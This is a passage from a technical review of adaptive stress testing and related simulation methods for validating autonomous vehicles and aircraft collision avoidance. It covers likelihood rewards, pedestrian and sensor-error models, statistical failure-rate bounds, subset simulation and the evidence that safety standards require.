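They searched 20 traffic situations with three small, openly available models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and Dolphin 3.0 and Qwen 3 with 8 billion each. The table gives the average share of texts for which the five answers included at least three different actions when one of the two measures of inconsistency was the reward.

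| Model | Search of the whole space | About 60 texts, long sequences of changes | About 60 texts, short sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Dolphin | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen | 24% | 18% | 27% |

Chakraborty and colleagues take the similar figures to show that searching a quarter of the texts describes a model about as well as searching all of them. The figures also suggest that the search had little success in finding the unstable texts. A random choice of 60 texts would give roughly the same share as the whole set, and a search that focused on the unstable ones should do clearly better. With only 240 possibilities, a clever search has little to gain. Trying everything took 24,000 answers for 20 situations, which they estimate would cost upwards of $100 with a paid model.

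The findings about the models themselves are more useful. In a separate test without a search, shuffling the details often changed the models' decisions, even when every number was correct. Order would not normally affect a conventional planner that reads positions from a list of vehicles. Llama's choice varied among three or more actions for most of the texts, so it was unreliable almost regardless of the search. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the method reveals little about a model like that.

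The results were also tried as a warning system. For a new situation, the computer finds the most similar of the 20 searched ones and uses it to predict whether the model's answers will be inconsistent. The predictions scored between 45% and 88%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. For Llama, one partial search gave better predictions than the full search, which is hard to explain except by chance, given the small number of situations. Texts chosen to make Qwen drive badly caused some crashes over ten simulated drives, but not consistently.

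All three models are far less capable than the leading ones of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would drive.

### Networks that drive from camera images

An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into driving commands or a path, so there is no intermediate list of vehicles to which a search could add errors. Chakraborty and colleagues leave such systems, including vision-language-action models (which take both images and written instructions), to future work. They are encouraged by a 2020 study in which Julian and colleagues used AST to alter the images that a neural-network controller received. The camera-driven car that Sharif and Marijan tested in CARLA was an end-to-end network, but they did not use AST to test it.

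To test end-to-end models that follow spoken or written directions, *ICR-Drive* (2026) rewords the instruction and keeps the road and traffic the same. It uses controlled variations rather than an AST search. An AST search would need a probability for each wording, which would require finding out how passengers and dispatchers phrase their instructions. Assigning probabilities to images is even harder, because a camera frame has millions of pixel values and, as with the missing laser points, one cause such as glare can change many of them together.

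## Are the failures it finds really likely?

AST ranks failures by their probability, but the ranking can be wrong if the reward measures probability badly or the disturbance model poorly matches real pedestrians and sensors.

### Three measures of likelihood

The driving papers use three different rewards for a step without a collision. Two of them depend on the Mahalanobis distance, M, which is how many standard deviations a disturbance is from the average disturbance. For a single number x with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, M = |x| / σ.

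Koren et al. used −log(1 + M) in the first crossing test, and Corso et al. used −M in their crossing tests. Moss et al. and Warner et al. used log p(x), the logarithm of the probability density. For a Gaussian disturbance, this logarithm equals −M² / 2 minus a term that does not depend on x.

The three rewards agree on the ranking within a single step, but they can disagree about which sequence of several steps is more likely. For example (this is not from any of the papers), suppose a pedestrian has to gain 0.1 m/s within ten steps of 0.1 seconds, and accelerations have a variance of 0.1. The pedestrian can accelerate at 1.0 m/s² for one step or at 0.1 m/s² for all ten.

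| | One push of 1.0 m/s² | Ten pushes of 0.1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| M for each push | 3.16 | 0.316 |
| Total of −log(1 + M) | −1.43 | −2.75 |
| Total of −M | −3.16 | −3.16 |
| Total log-density, without the constant | −5 | −0.5 |

Under the Gaussian model, the ten small pushes have about 90 times the probability density of the single push. The reward −log(1 + M) ranks the single push higher, and −M gives both the same score.

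The difference between −log(1 + M) and the Gaussian log-density grows with the size of the movement. A pedestrian crossing at 1.4 m/s who slows down at 1 m/s², the limit in the research group's code, needs 14 steps to stop. The standard deviation across the road is 0.1 m/s², so M is 10 at each step. Stopping lowers the score by 14 × log(11) = 34 points with −log(1 + M), but by 14 × 10² / 2 = 700 points with the Gaussian log-density. The path that tree search found in the first crossing scenario, where the pedestrian nearly stops, scored −71 without its sensor errors, and would have scored far worse with the log-density as the reward.

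The scores from that test therefore do not translate into probabilities. The network's smoother path would probably still have beaten the tree search's if both had been scored by log-density, because log-density penalises sudden movements more heavily.

Both stand-ins also penalise disturbances less when they coincide. If the pedestrian's acceleration and a sensor error are each one standard deviation from average, the total penalty under −M is 1.41 when they occur in the same step and 2 when they occur in different steps. Under the Gaussian log-density it is 1 in both cases, as it should be for independent disturbances.

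### A pedestrian who almost never stops

Stopping is nearly impossible under the Gaussian model because each acceleration is independent of the last and averages zero, so the accelerations mostly cancel out. Over 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, the change in walking speed across the road has a standard deviation of only 0.1 × 0.1 × √50 = 0.07 m/s. A pedestrian who sets out at 1.4 m/s is still walking at 1.2 to 1.6 m/s five seconds later in nearly every random run.

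Real people often stop at the curb, usually because a car is coming, but the crossing test gives a step in front of a fast car the same probability as the same step on an empty road. The collision that exposed the curb fault had a near-perfect score of −1.7 because the pedestrian kept walking. Many people would have seen the car and waited, so the score probably makes that collision look more common than it is. The fault still needs fixing because some people do not look.

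Traffic researchers have models in which the pedestrian responds to the car. Some use the time until the car arrives, its speed, and how long the person has waited to estimate the probability that the person starts to cross. Wang, Ebel and colleagues point out in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (September 2026) that most such models cover only the decision to start. Their model covers the whole crossing and runs in the CARLA simulator.

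Their simulated pedestrian has limits like those of a person:

- It receives noisy distances to at most two approaching vehicles per lane, within 70 m.
- It chooses between stopping, walking, running and stepping back every 0.3 seconds.
- A change of movement begins after a random delay, which averages 0.35 seconds.

The model learned to cross by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the other side, a large penalty for a collision, and smaller penalties for time, effort and near misses. In denser traffic it hesitated more often and abandoned more crossings. After a long wait it accepted gaps that it had at first rejected. When two vehicles would arrive at the same time, it was more likely to cross in front of the faster one, as people do in experiments. This matters for safety tests because the faster vehicle needs more room to stop.

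Vehicles hit this pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000 runs, compared with 23.3% of 2,000 runs for CARLA's standard walker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 7.5% is still higher than the rate in real traffic. If AST used the model unchanged, it would greatly overestimate the probability of pedestrians' mistakes. The comparison with human behaviour is also mostly about the direction of each trend. The model does not cover jaywalking or traffic signals.

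The model could still give AST better disturbances to search over. The errors in the pedestrian's view and the delay before each movement both have stated distributions. If AST controlled these errors and delays, it would have to cause a collision through a mistake a person might make, such as misjudging the distance to a car, instead of through arbitrary pushes.

### Learning sensor errors from data

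Most of the driving tests also assume a distribution for sensor errors. Moss and colleagues learned theirs with a mixture density network, a neural network whose output describes a probability distribution. The method has three steps:

1. The perception software runs in simulation, and the computer records the difference between the true and perceived positions and velocities.
2. The network receives the true state, s, and outputs the weights, centres and spreads of several Gaussians. Training adjusts it until the recorded errors have a high density.
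3. AST uses the weighted sum of these Gaussians as its disturbance model.

With two Gaussians, the density of an error x is

p(x | s) = w₁(s) × N(x; μ₁(s), Σ₁(s)) + w₂(s) × N(x; μ₂(s), Σ₂(s)),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Suppose a detector usually places a car within 0.3 m of its true position, but one time in twenty confuses it with another car 4 m further back. A single Gaussian would have to spread over the whole range. Two can represent both cases, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, and the weights can change with distance.

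Moss and colleagues tested the network on Gaussian noise they had generated themselves, so they knew the true distribution. They measured how far each model was from it with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For errors in the other vehicle's position, the divergence was 0.16 for the learned model and 21.9 for the baseline. For errors in both vehicles' positions, it was 0.01 and 2.4, respectively.

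The baseline consisted of Gaussians with randomly generated parameters, which are easy to beat. A mixture of two Gaussians should also easily reproduce a single Gaussian. The result shows that the training works, but not that the network can capture the errors of a real camera.

#### Errors from real recordings

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted an error model to real data. They ran Apollo's perception software on the nuScenes recordings and compared its output with the labelled positions. Their model divides the area around the car into zones and distinguishes four levels of visibility. For each combination of zone and visibility, it gives the probability of detecting an object, which depends on whether the software detected that object at the previous step. It also gives a Gaussian distribution, with a mean that can be nonzero, for the errors in distance and angle.

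They then put these errors into simulated drives with Apollo's planner and a jaywalking pedestrian. With errors fitted to the camera alone, the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs. With errors fitted to lidar, or to all the sensors together, it never came that close. The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position errors kept the planner from recognising the coming collision.

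Independent errors had done much less harm in an earlier experiment. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) added Gaussian errors with standard deviations of up to 12% of the distance and 1.5 degrees of angle, which made no major difference to safety when a pedestrian jaywalked. In a separate test, the car followed another vehicle that sometimes vanished from the car's list of objects. Raising the detection rate above about 75% brought no further improvement, while the length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect.

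The two experiments used different versions of Apollo, so the errors may not be the only cause of the difference between them. Still, both give reason to model how errors persist. The mixture density network does not, because its distribution depends on the current state and not on the previous error. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, describes models that estimate each error from the one before it and reports that recurrent networks can capture longer patterns.

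*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) used a learned error model in place of a camera-based obstacle detector to find rare failures of an automatic braking system. Validating such a model is harder than using it. Piazzoni and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that a model fitted to real data needs physical tests to be properly validated, because the vehicle has to behave with the model as it would with the real sensors.

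### Can one noise model cover every sensor?

Warner and colleagues argue that they do not need to measure real sensors, because the truck's noise model specifies the largest errors a sensor may make. They conclude that the truck should be at least as safe with any sensor that meets this specification as it was in the simulation. If the argument holds, one test covers all such sensors.

Navigation engineers have a precise version of this idea, called an overbound. *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* (2025) defines a Gaussian centred on zero as an overbound if it assigns errors beyond any given size, in each direction, at least as much probability as they really have.

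Even a correct overbound describes the error at only one moment. *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure* (García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel, 2020) explains that such a bound ignores correlation over time, so it does not directly apply to filters that combine successive measurements. A vehicle's tracker is one such filter.

In an extreme case, a sensor might draw one random error from the specified Gaussian at the start of each run and keep it until the end. Its error at each step would still have the specified distribution, but in 16% of runs it would place the other vehicle more than one standard deviation too far to the left the whole time. If the errors were independent from step to step, the chance of this happening for 20 steps in a row would be about 1 in 10¹⁶.

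The truck's collisions required this kind of pattern, a run of errors to the left while the other vehicle merged. For a vehicle one lane over, one standard deviation of error is about 22 cm, and the paper does not show whether a steady error of that size would cause a collision. If it would, a sensor that meets the specification could cause the collision far more often than the noise model implies. The 2,000 random runs without a collision do not rule this out, because their errors were also independent.

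*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists sudden jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias as three common kinds of perception error. Of these, the truck's noise model includes only measurement noise. It also omits missed detections, which did more harm than position noise in the 2020 Apollo experiments.

#### Letting errors persist

A Gauss–Markov process is a simple model of errors that persist. Each new error is

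aₙ = α × aₙ₋₁ + σ × √(1 − α²) × wₙ,

where wₙ is fresh Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 and α = e^(−Δt / τ). Here Δt is the time step, and the time constant τ sets how long an error lasts. AST could choose wₙ at each step and leave the rest of its method unchanged.

Suppose the search holds an error at one standard deviation for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. If the errors are independent from step to step, this lowers the log-density by 20 × 0.5 = 10 compared with a run without errors. If they are correlated with a τ of one second, the log-density falls by only about 1, because most of each error carries over from the step before, so the same failure would rank much higher.

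Choosing the time constant τ is difficult. García Crespillo and colleagues show that assuming the longest plausible value is not always the cautious choice. If τ lies between τmin and τmax, their bound uses √(τmin × τmax) as the time constant and multiplies the variance by √(τmax / τmin). For a range of 10 to 100 seconds, this gives a time constant of 31.6 seconds and 3.16 times the variance. The bound is guaranteed to hold for linear estimators such as the Kalman filter. A planner that chooses between braking and changing lanes is not linear, so a tester would still have to try several values of τ.

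### What a log-probability gap of 1,380 means

In the truck test, AST's collisions had an average log-probability of −2,870, and those from diffusion sampling had an average of −1,491. Taken literally, the difference of about 1,380 means that a typical AST collision is 10⁵⁹⁹ times less likely than a typical one from diffusion sampling. Small differences at each step can add up to a gap this large, so it doesn't necessarily mean that AST's collisions involve bizarre sensor errors.

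Warner and colleagues do not report the time step or the number of steps, so this is a rough estimate based on the noise model. For a vehicle 20 m ahead and one lane over, an ordinary random error has an average log-density of about −1.7. If the errors in the diffusion collisions were of ordinary size, −1,491 would correspond to about 900 steps. If AST's collisions took equally long, errors about 1.6 times the ordinary size would explain the entire gap. A real sensor's errors could easily differ from the assumed standard deviations by that much.

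Differences in run length would change the estimate, because Warner and colleagues add up the log-probability only until the collision, so a later collision has more terms in its sum. Ordinary noise would produce AST's total if it lasted 1.9 times as long. Run length could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since every collision happened during the same manoeuvre.

If the runs differ in length, the gap in log-density also depends on the units. Switching from metres to centimetres lowers the log-density by 9.2 at every step, so if AST's runs were 100 steps longer, the gap would widen by about 920.

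Warner and colleagues also describe the diffusion collisions as about as likely as the random runs. However, their likelihood totals for the random runs cover the full length of each run, because none ended early in a collision. Over the same number of steps, the diffusion collisions may be less likely than random noise.

The average of M² per step would be easier to interpret than the total. For two independent Gaussian errors, it is 2 under ordinary noise, regardless of the units or the length of the run. A value of 5 would mean that a failure needs errors about 1.6 times the usual size.

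### From the simulator to the road

Warner and colleagues did not examine whether the truck's failures would occur outside the simulator. The closest evidence comes from tests that did not use AST. Tian and colleagues, for example, reproduced more than 60% of the sensor-fault violations they selected on a real vehicle.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a similar check with a pedestrian. A car running Apollo turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian walks partway across, hesitates and continues. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions and counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. About 2% were unsafe. They then recreated seven versions at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

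| Result in simulation | Versions tested | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five unsafe runs in the first row was a collision. The simulator was clearly useful for choosing which tests to run, although 23 runs are a small sample. It was less reliable at predicting individual runs. In one version, the closest distance was 5.85 m in simulation but 1.94 m in a run on the track. In another, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs on the track.

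The same version could also fail for different reasons. In the collision, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The researchers blamed another unsafe run of that version on the planner, which kept switching between yielding and going first. Reproducing an unsafe outcome on a track therefore does not prove that the simulator found the right fault.

AST's failures would be harder to check on a track. The track test had only three settings: when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they paused. Even so, eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs. An AST failure specifies a new disturbance at every step, and a test team cannot make a real lidar produce a chosen sequence of position errors. The team could instead add the errors to the software's measurements while the car drives on the track. That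 would test the planner and the vehicle's physics, but not whether a real sensor would ever make those errors.

Crash records could show whether the failures that AST rates as likely resemble real crashes. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, instead use the records to generate scenarios for a simulator. From 2,295 automated-vehicle crashes reported to the US road safety agency, they kept 235 that had a readable description and involved only movements their simulator could easily reproduce. Of these, 214 happened at intersections.

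A language model then rewrote the descriptions as simulated scenarios, changing details that did not suit the simulator. A further step could adjust a scenario to bring the vehicles closer together. The scenarios are therefore variations on real crashes and do not test whether a failure found in simulation also happens on the road.

Researchers could compare the movements of road users in AST's failures with crash records, but comparing sensor errors would be harder because an outside observer cannot see them. The records also leave out encounters that ended safely, so they can show that a kind of crash happens, but not how often the situation leading up to it ends in a crash.

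## What can a search say about how safe a vehicle is?

A realistic failure is worth fixing, but a developer cannot judge from it how safe the vehicle is overall. There are three kinds of safety claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does AST provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle can fail in a particular way | One reproducible run that ends in the failure | Yes, for the simulator used |
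| The vehicle fails at a particular rate | Runs with disturbances at their natural frequency, or a correction for any other frequency | No |
| The vehicle has no failures left to find | A proof that covers every possible disturbance | No |

Several of AST's developers draw the same boundaries in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They call the probability of failure important for acceptance and certification, but leave the second claim to other algorithms.

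### Why the failure rate under search is not a crash rate

The commercial truck planner collided in none of 2,000 random runs, in 3.1% of the runs from diffusion sampling and in 94.6% of the runs from AST. The planner, the scene and the noise model were the same each time, so the differences come from how each method chose the sensor errors. In Warner and colleagues' preparatory runs, changing the solver's settings alone moved AST's failure rate from 3% to 100%.

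The rate at which a search finds collisions mainly measures the solver's performance. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* uses it to indicate how little computing time a method wastes on runs without a collision.

In aviation, both kinds of figure are available for ACAS X, and the one from the search is about 1,000 times as high. Lee and colleagues' tree search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Separate studies simulated about six million encounters from the same statistical model of air traffic and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at 1.7 in 10,000. The studies tested different versions of ACAS X, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the search had 2,000 attempts at each encounter and only one had to end in a near mid-air collision.

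Search results can still help compare two systems. Lee and colleagues also ran *differential* stress testing, which looks for encounters where one system fails and the other does not. They searched 2,700 encounters for cases where only ACAS X failed, and 2,700 for cases where only TCAS, the older system, failed. The search returned the ten best paths for each encounter.

| | Only ACAS X fails | Only TCAS fails |
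|---|---|---|
| Paths with a near collision | 28 | 39 |
| Encounters these paths came from | 10 | 22 |

TCAS did worse than the other system in the search, as it had in random simulation. It did 1.4 times as badly counting paths and 2.2 times as badly counting encounters, while in random simulation with the same traffic model its collision probability was 1.25 times the other system's. The search and the simulation both ranked TCAS as less safe, but the search's counts do not show how much less safe it is. A developer could use the method in the same way to compare two versions of driving software.

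### What 2,000 runs without a collision show

Random runs can support a claim about the rate even if none of them ends in a collision. If each run has a probability p of a collision, the chance of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 2,000 runs gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015.

We can be 95% confident that the truck planner collides in at most about 0.15% of such runs. If the true rate were higher, 2,000 runs would have produced at least one collision more than 95% of the time. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the same reasoning to fatal accidents per kilometre.

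The survey on black-box validation gives a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, but it is much weaker when failures are rare. For the truck, it gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, and lowering that limit to 0.15% would take about 820,000 runs.

Even the tighter limit, 0.15%, is not reassuring, because it is one collision in about 670 cut-ins. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million runs without a collision. One computer would take about four and a half years to do them at the speed of the truck test. A thousand computers could finish in less than two days, for about $47,000 at the rental price that Warner and colleagues report, not counting the simulator.

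More runs would tighten the limit, but it would still apply only to one cut-in scene, one version of the software, and sensor errors that are independent from one moment to the next. If real errors persist, the rate on the road could be higher than the limit. A new version of the planner would need its own runs.

### Why an unsuccessful search gives no such limit

The calculation above works because each run is an independent draw from the disturbance model. A solver chooses disturbances based on earlier runs, so its runs are not independent, and 2,000 of them may be variations on the same scenario.

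In 82 of Lee and colleagues' 100 encounters, the search found no near collision. They write that it is uncertain whether a near collision was impossible or the algorithm had failed to find one. In a further experiment on 100 encounters, the search found near collisions in more of them as it was given more computing time. Some of the searches that found none had therefore stopped too soon. Similarly, at the crosswalk, the general network missed collisions that separately trained networks found from the same starting positions.

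Tree search is guaranteed in theory to converge on the best solution as the number of iterations grows without limit, but a tester cannot use that guarantee to determine how close 2,000 iterations have come. A search that begins with failures from a simple simulator can also miss failures that occur only in the detailed one.

A tester could learn how much an unsuccessful search means by planting known faults in the software and counting how many the search finds. The first crossing test did this with a single fault, the driver model's blindness to people beyond the curb. A solver that finds 19 of 20 varied faults justifies more confidence than one that finds 5, although it may still miss kinds of faults that nobody planted.

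Another approach described in the survey is to measure how evenly the tests fill the space of possible disturbances. This is impractical for long sequences. A 50-step run at the crossing takes 300 numbers to specify, and trying just two values for each would require about 10⁹⁰ runs.

### Two vehicles with the same likeliest failure

Even a search that always finds the most likely failure would not reveal the failure rate. Suppose a run has 100 steps, each with an independent Gaussian sensor error. Vehicle A fails only if the error at step 50 is more than three standard deviations to the left, while Vehicle B fails if the error at *any* step is that large.

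The most likely failure has the same probability density for both vehicles. In each case, it consists of one error of just over three standard deviations and no error at the other 99 steps. AST would therefore give both vehicles the same score, even though vehicle A fails in 0.13% of random runs and vehicle B fails in 1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰ = 12.6%.

Vehicle B fails more often because it has 100 equally likely ways to fail. The bound in Koren and colleagues' 2020 formulation applies to each of the other failures individually and does not limit their number or total probability.

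### How to estimate the rate of rare failures

A tester can search for failures and still estimate their rate by correcting for the search's bias, a method called importance sampling. Each collision is weighted by p(x) / q(x), where p(x) is the probability of its disturbance sequence x under the disturbance model and q(x) is the probability that the search produces x. If the search produces a sequence 1,000 times as often as the model would, a collision from that sequence counts as a thousandth of a collision. Innes and Ramamoorthy learned a sampling distribution for this purpose in their test of automatic braking.

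The truck study's title mentions importance sampling, but its failure rates of 94.6% and 3.1% are unweighted shares of runs. Weighting AST's runs would probably underestimate the failure rate, because the trained network nearly always produces the same pattern of errors and other kinds of collision would hardly appear in the sample. Very large weights are a sign of bad sampling, but they won't appear if the sample contains none of those other collisions.

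#### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. As *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) explains, the probability of the rare event is then a product of larger probabilities, which are easier to estimate. For a collision, it could work like this:

1. The computer simulates 1,000 random runs. In the most dangerous 100, the vehicles come within 4 m of each other, so the probability of coming that close is about 0.1.
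2. Starting from those 100 runs, it produces 900 more in which the vehicles also come within 4 m. In the most dangerous 100 of these 1,000, they come within 2 m.
3. It repeats the process from those 100 runs, and the new threshold is 1 m.
4. It repeats the process once more, and 300 of the last 1,000 runs end in a collision.

With subset simulation, the estimated probability of a collision is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003, which takes 3,700 runs to calculate. Random testing would produce about one collision in that many runs. If collisions were ten times rarer, subset simulation would need about 900 more runs, while random testing would need ten times as many runs as before for the same accuracy.

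Each round generates new runs by *Markov chain Monte Carlo* sampling. The computer makes a small random change to the disturbances of an existing run. If the vehicles still come close enough, it accepts the change with a probability that depends on how likely the new disturbances are. If it rejects the change, it counts the old run again. This rule keeps the runs in their natural proportions, which is why the shares at each stage can be multiplied. Adaptive versions adjust the size of the changes during sampling. Diffusion sampling also lowers a distance threshold in rounds, but it draws new runs from a neural network that may not reproduce these proportions.

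*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) notes that the method's Markov chain samples depend on one another, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent runs. The chains can also stay close to where they started. If the first 100 near misses all involve a vehicle from the left, later rounds may never reach collisions with vehicles from the right.

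#### What practitioners said

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers on testing to 21 practitioners at a long-established automotive company. In one of the papers, Ji and colleagues use recorded traffic to model how vehicles follow each other, then estimate a driving system's failure rate with subset simulation and adaptive Markov chain sampling. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but that these work poorly when a scenario takes many numbers to describe.

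*Imprecise Subset Simulation* (2021) attributes the popularity of subset simulation to its efficiency on problems with many variables. The harder part may be obtaining a realistic probability distribution over so many variables. The practitioners raised this difficulty about another paper, noting that a model has to capture complex correlations between the variables.

The review also shows how little research addresses when testing is complete. The practitioners chose two questions as the most important: how to test *end-to-end* systems, which use a single network to turn sensor input into driving, and how to argue that such testing is complete. Out of 1,389 papers, Song and colleagues selected 16 on the first question, all about generating critical scenarios, and only one on the second. Five people at one company voted on these priorities, so other companies may have different ones.

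None of the 17 papers appears to use AST, but some of the practitioners' comments apply to it. They doubted that two reinforcement learning methods, which reward only violations of requirements, would produce realistic scenarios. AST addresses this objection by rewarding likely disturbances, provided the disturbance model is realistic.

### Does passing a hard test mean passing easier ones?

A developer who has fixed the worst collision found in a search might assume that the vehicle can now handle milder versions of the same situation. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that this does not follow. They tested eight openly available driving systems for two properties:

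- *Rationality*: if the system passes a critical test, it also passes less critical ones.
- *Determinacy*: if the system completes a manoeuvre from one state, it also completes it from every state along the way.

Most of the eight did not have these properties, partly because driving software chooses between different manoeuvres. For example, a car that has to cross a stream of traffic might wait when the gap is two seconds and cross safely when it is six, but set off and then hesitate when it is four. It would then fail the four-second test despite passing the harder two-second one.

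AST is less exposed to this problem than a search for the worst case, because it simulates each sequence instead of inferring the result from a harder one. Its reward also favours collisions that need only mild disturbances, so it would rank the failure at four seconds highly if a four-second gap were common. That failure could still be difficult to find. The distance penalty guides the solver from near misses to collisions, but an inconsistent driver may collide only in a narrow range of situations and avoid a collision by a wide margin in those just outside it.

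After repairing a fault, a developer has to repeat the search on the new software, because rerunning the old collision shows only that this one sequence no longer causes a crash. It can also be unclear which tests are milder. In the calculation of the curb fault, the car hit a pedestrian walking at 1.0 m/s but stopped for one walking at 1.4 m/s. A tester who assumed that faster pedestrians are always harder to avoid would have tested only the faster one and missed the collision.

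When a test starts in the middle of a manoeuvre, the car's position and speed may not fully determine what it does next, because its behaviour can also depend on the memory of its tracker and planner. AST's replays restore that memory, whereas placing the car directly at the same position and speed does not.

The limit from random runs doesn't depend on either property. It holds for an erratic driver as well as a consistent one, because it is based only on how often collisions occur when disturbances arise at their natural frequency. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot give strong enough guarantees for essential properties of driving systems, and they recommend designing the software to be rational and determinate. The eight systems they studied are all openly available, so the results may not apply to proprietary planners such as the truck's.

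### What standards and regulators ask for

Safety standards define safety in terms of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A list of failures can show where the risk comes from, but it cannot by itself establish how probable or severe the harm is.

The closest match is ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality*, which deals with harm from a vehicle that works as built but is inadequately designed. Zhang and colleagues explain two of its terms, based on the 2019 specification that preceded the full 2022 standard. A *functional insufficiency* is a gap in the specification or a performance limit that creates an unreasonable risk. A *triggering condition* is the circumstance that sets off the resulting behaviour.

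AST can find both an insufficiency and its trigger. At the crosswalk, the insufficiency was the vehicle's rule of ignoring people beyond the curb, and the trigger was a pedestrian approaching at an ordinary pace. The truck test shows that certain position errors lead to a collision, but not what would cause a sensor to make those errors. Perception AST starts from a physical cause, rain, but does not test how rain affects the driving.

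ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, addresses collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. AST's likelihood score is relevant to whether a collision is foreseeable, and the fault rules and model drivers that testers have added are relevant to whether it is preventable.

Regulators also want evidence that the simulator is accurate. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, allows simulation, particularly for situations that are difficult to create on a track or in traffic. The manufacturer must show that the tool is valid for the scenario being tested and that its results correlate with physical tests. For AST, this would mean reproducing at least some of the failures it finds with a real vehicle, which is hard when a failure depends on a precise sequence of sensor errors.

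The history of ACAS X shows how a failure search can complement other safety evidence. Its safety figures came from random simulation, including one set of 75 million encounters, while AST was used to search for the rare failures that remained. In one, three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and none of them moved out of the way. The development team already knew of this problem and was working on it. Lee and colleagues' results went to the team to guide its work and help assess the remaining risk. RTCA, the US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018.
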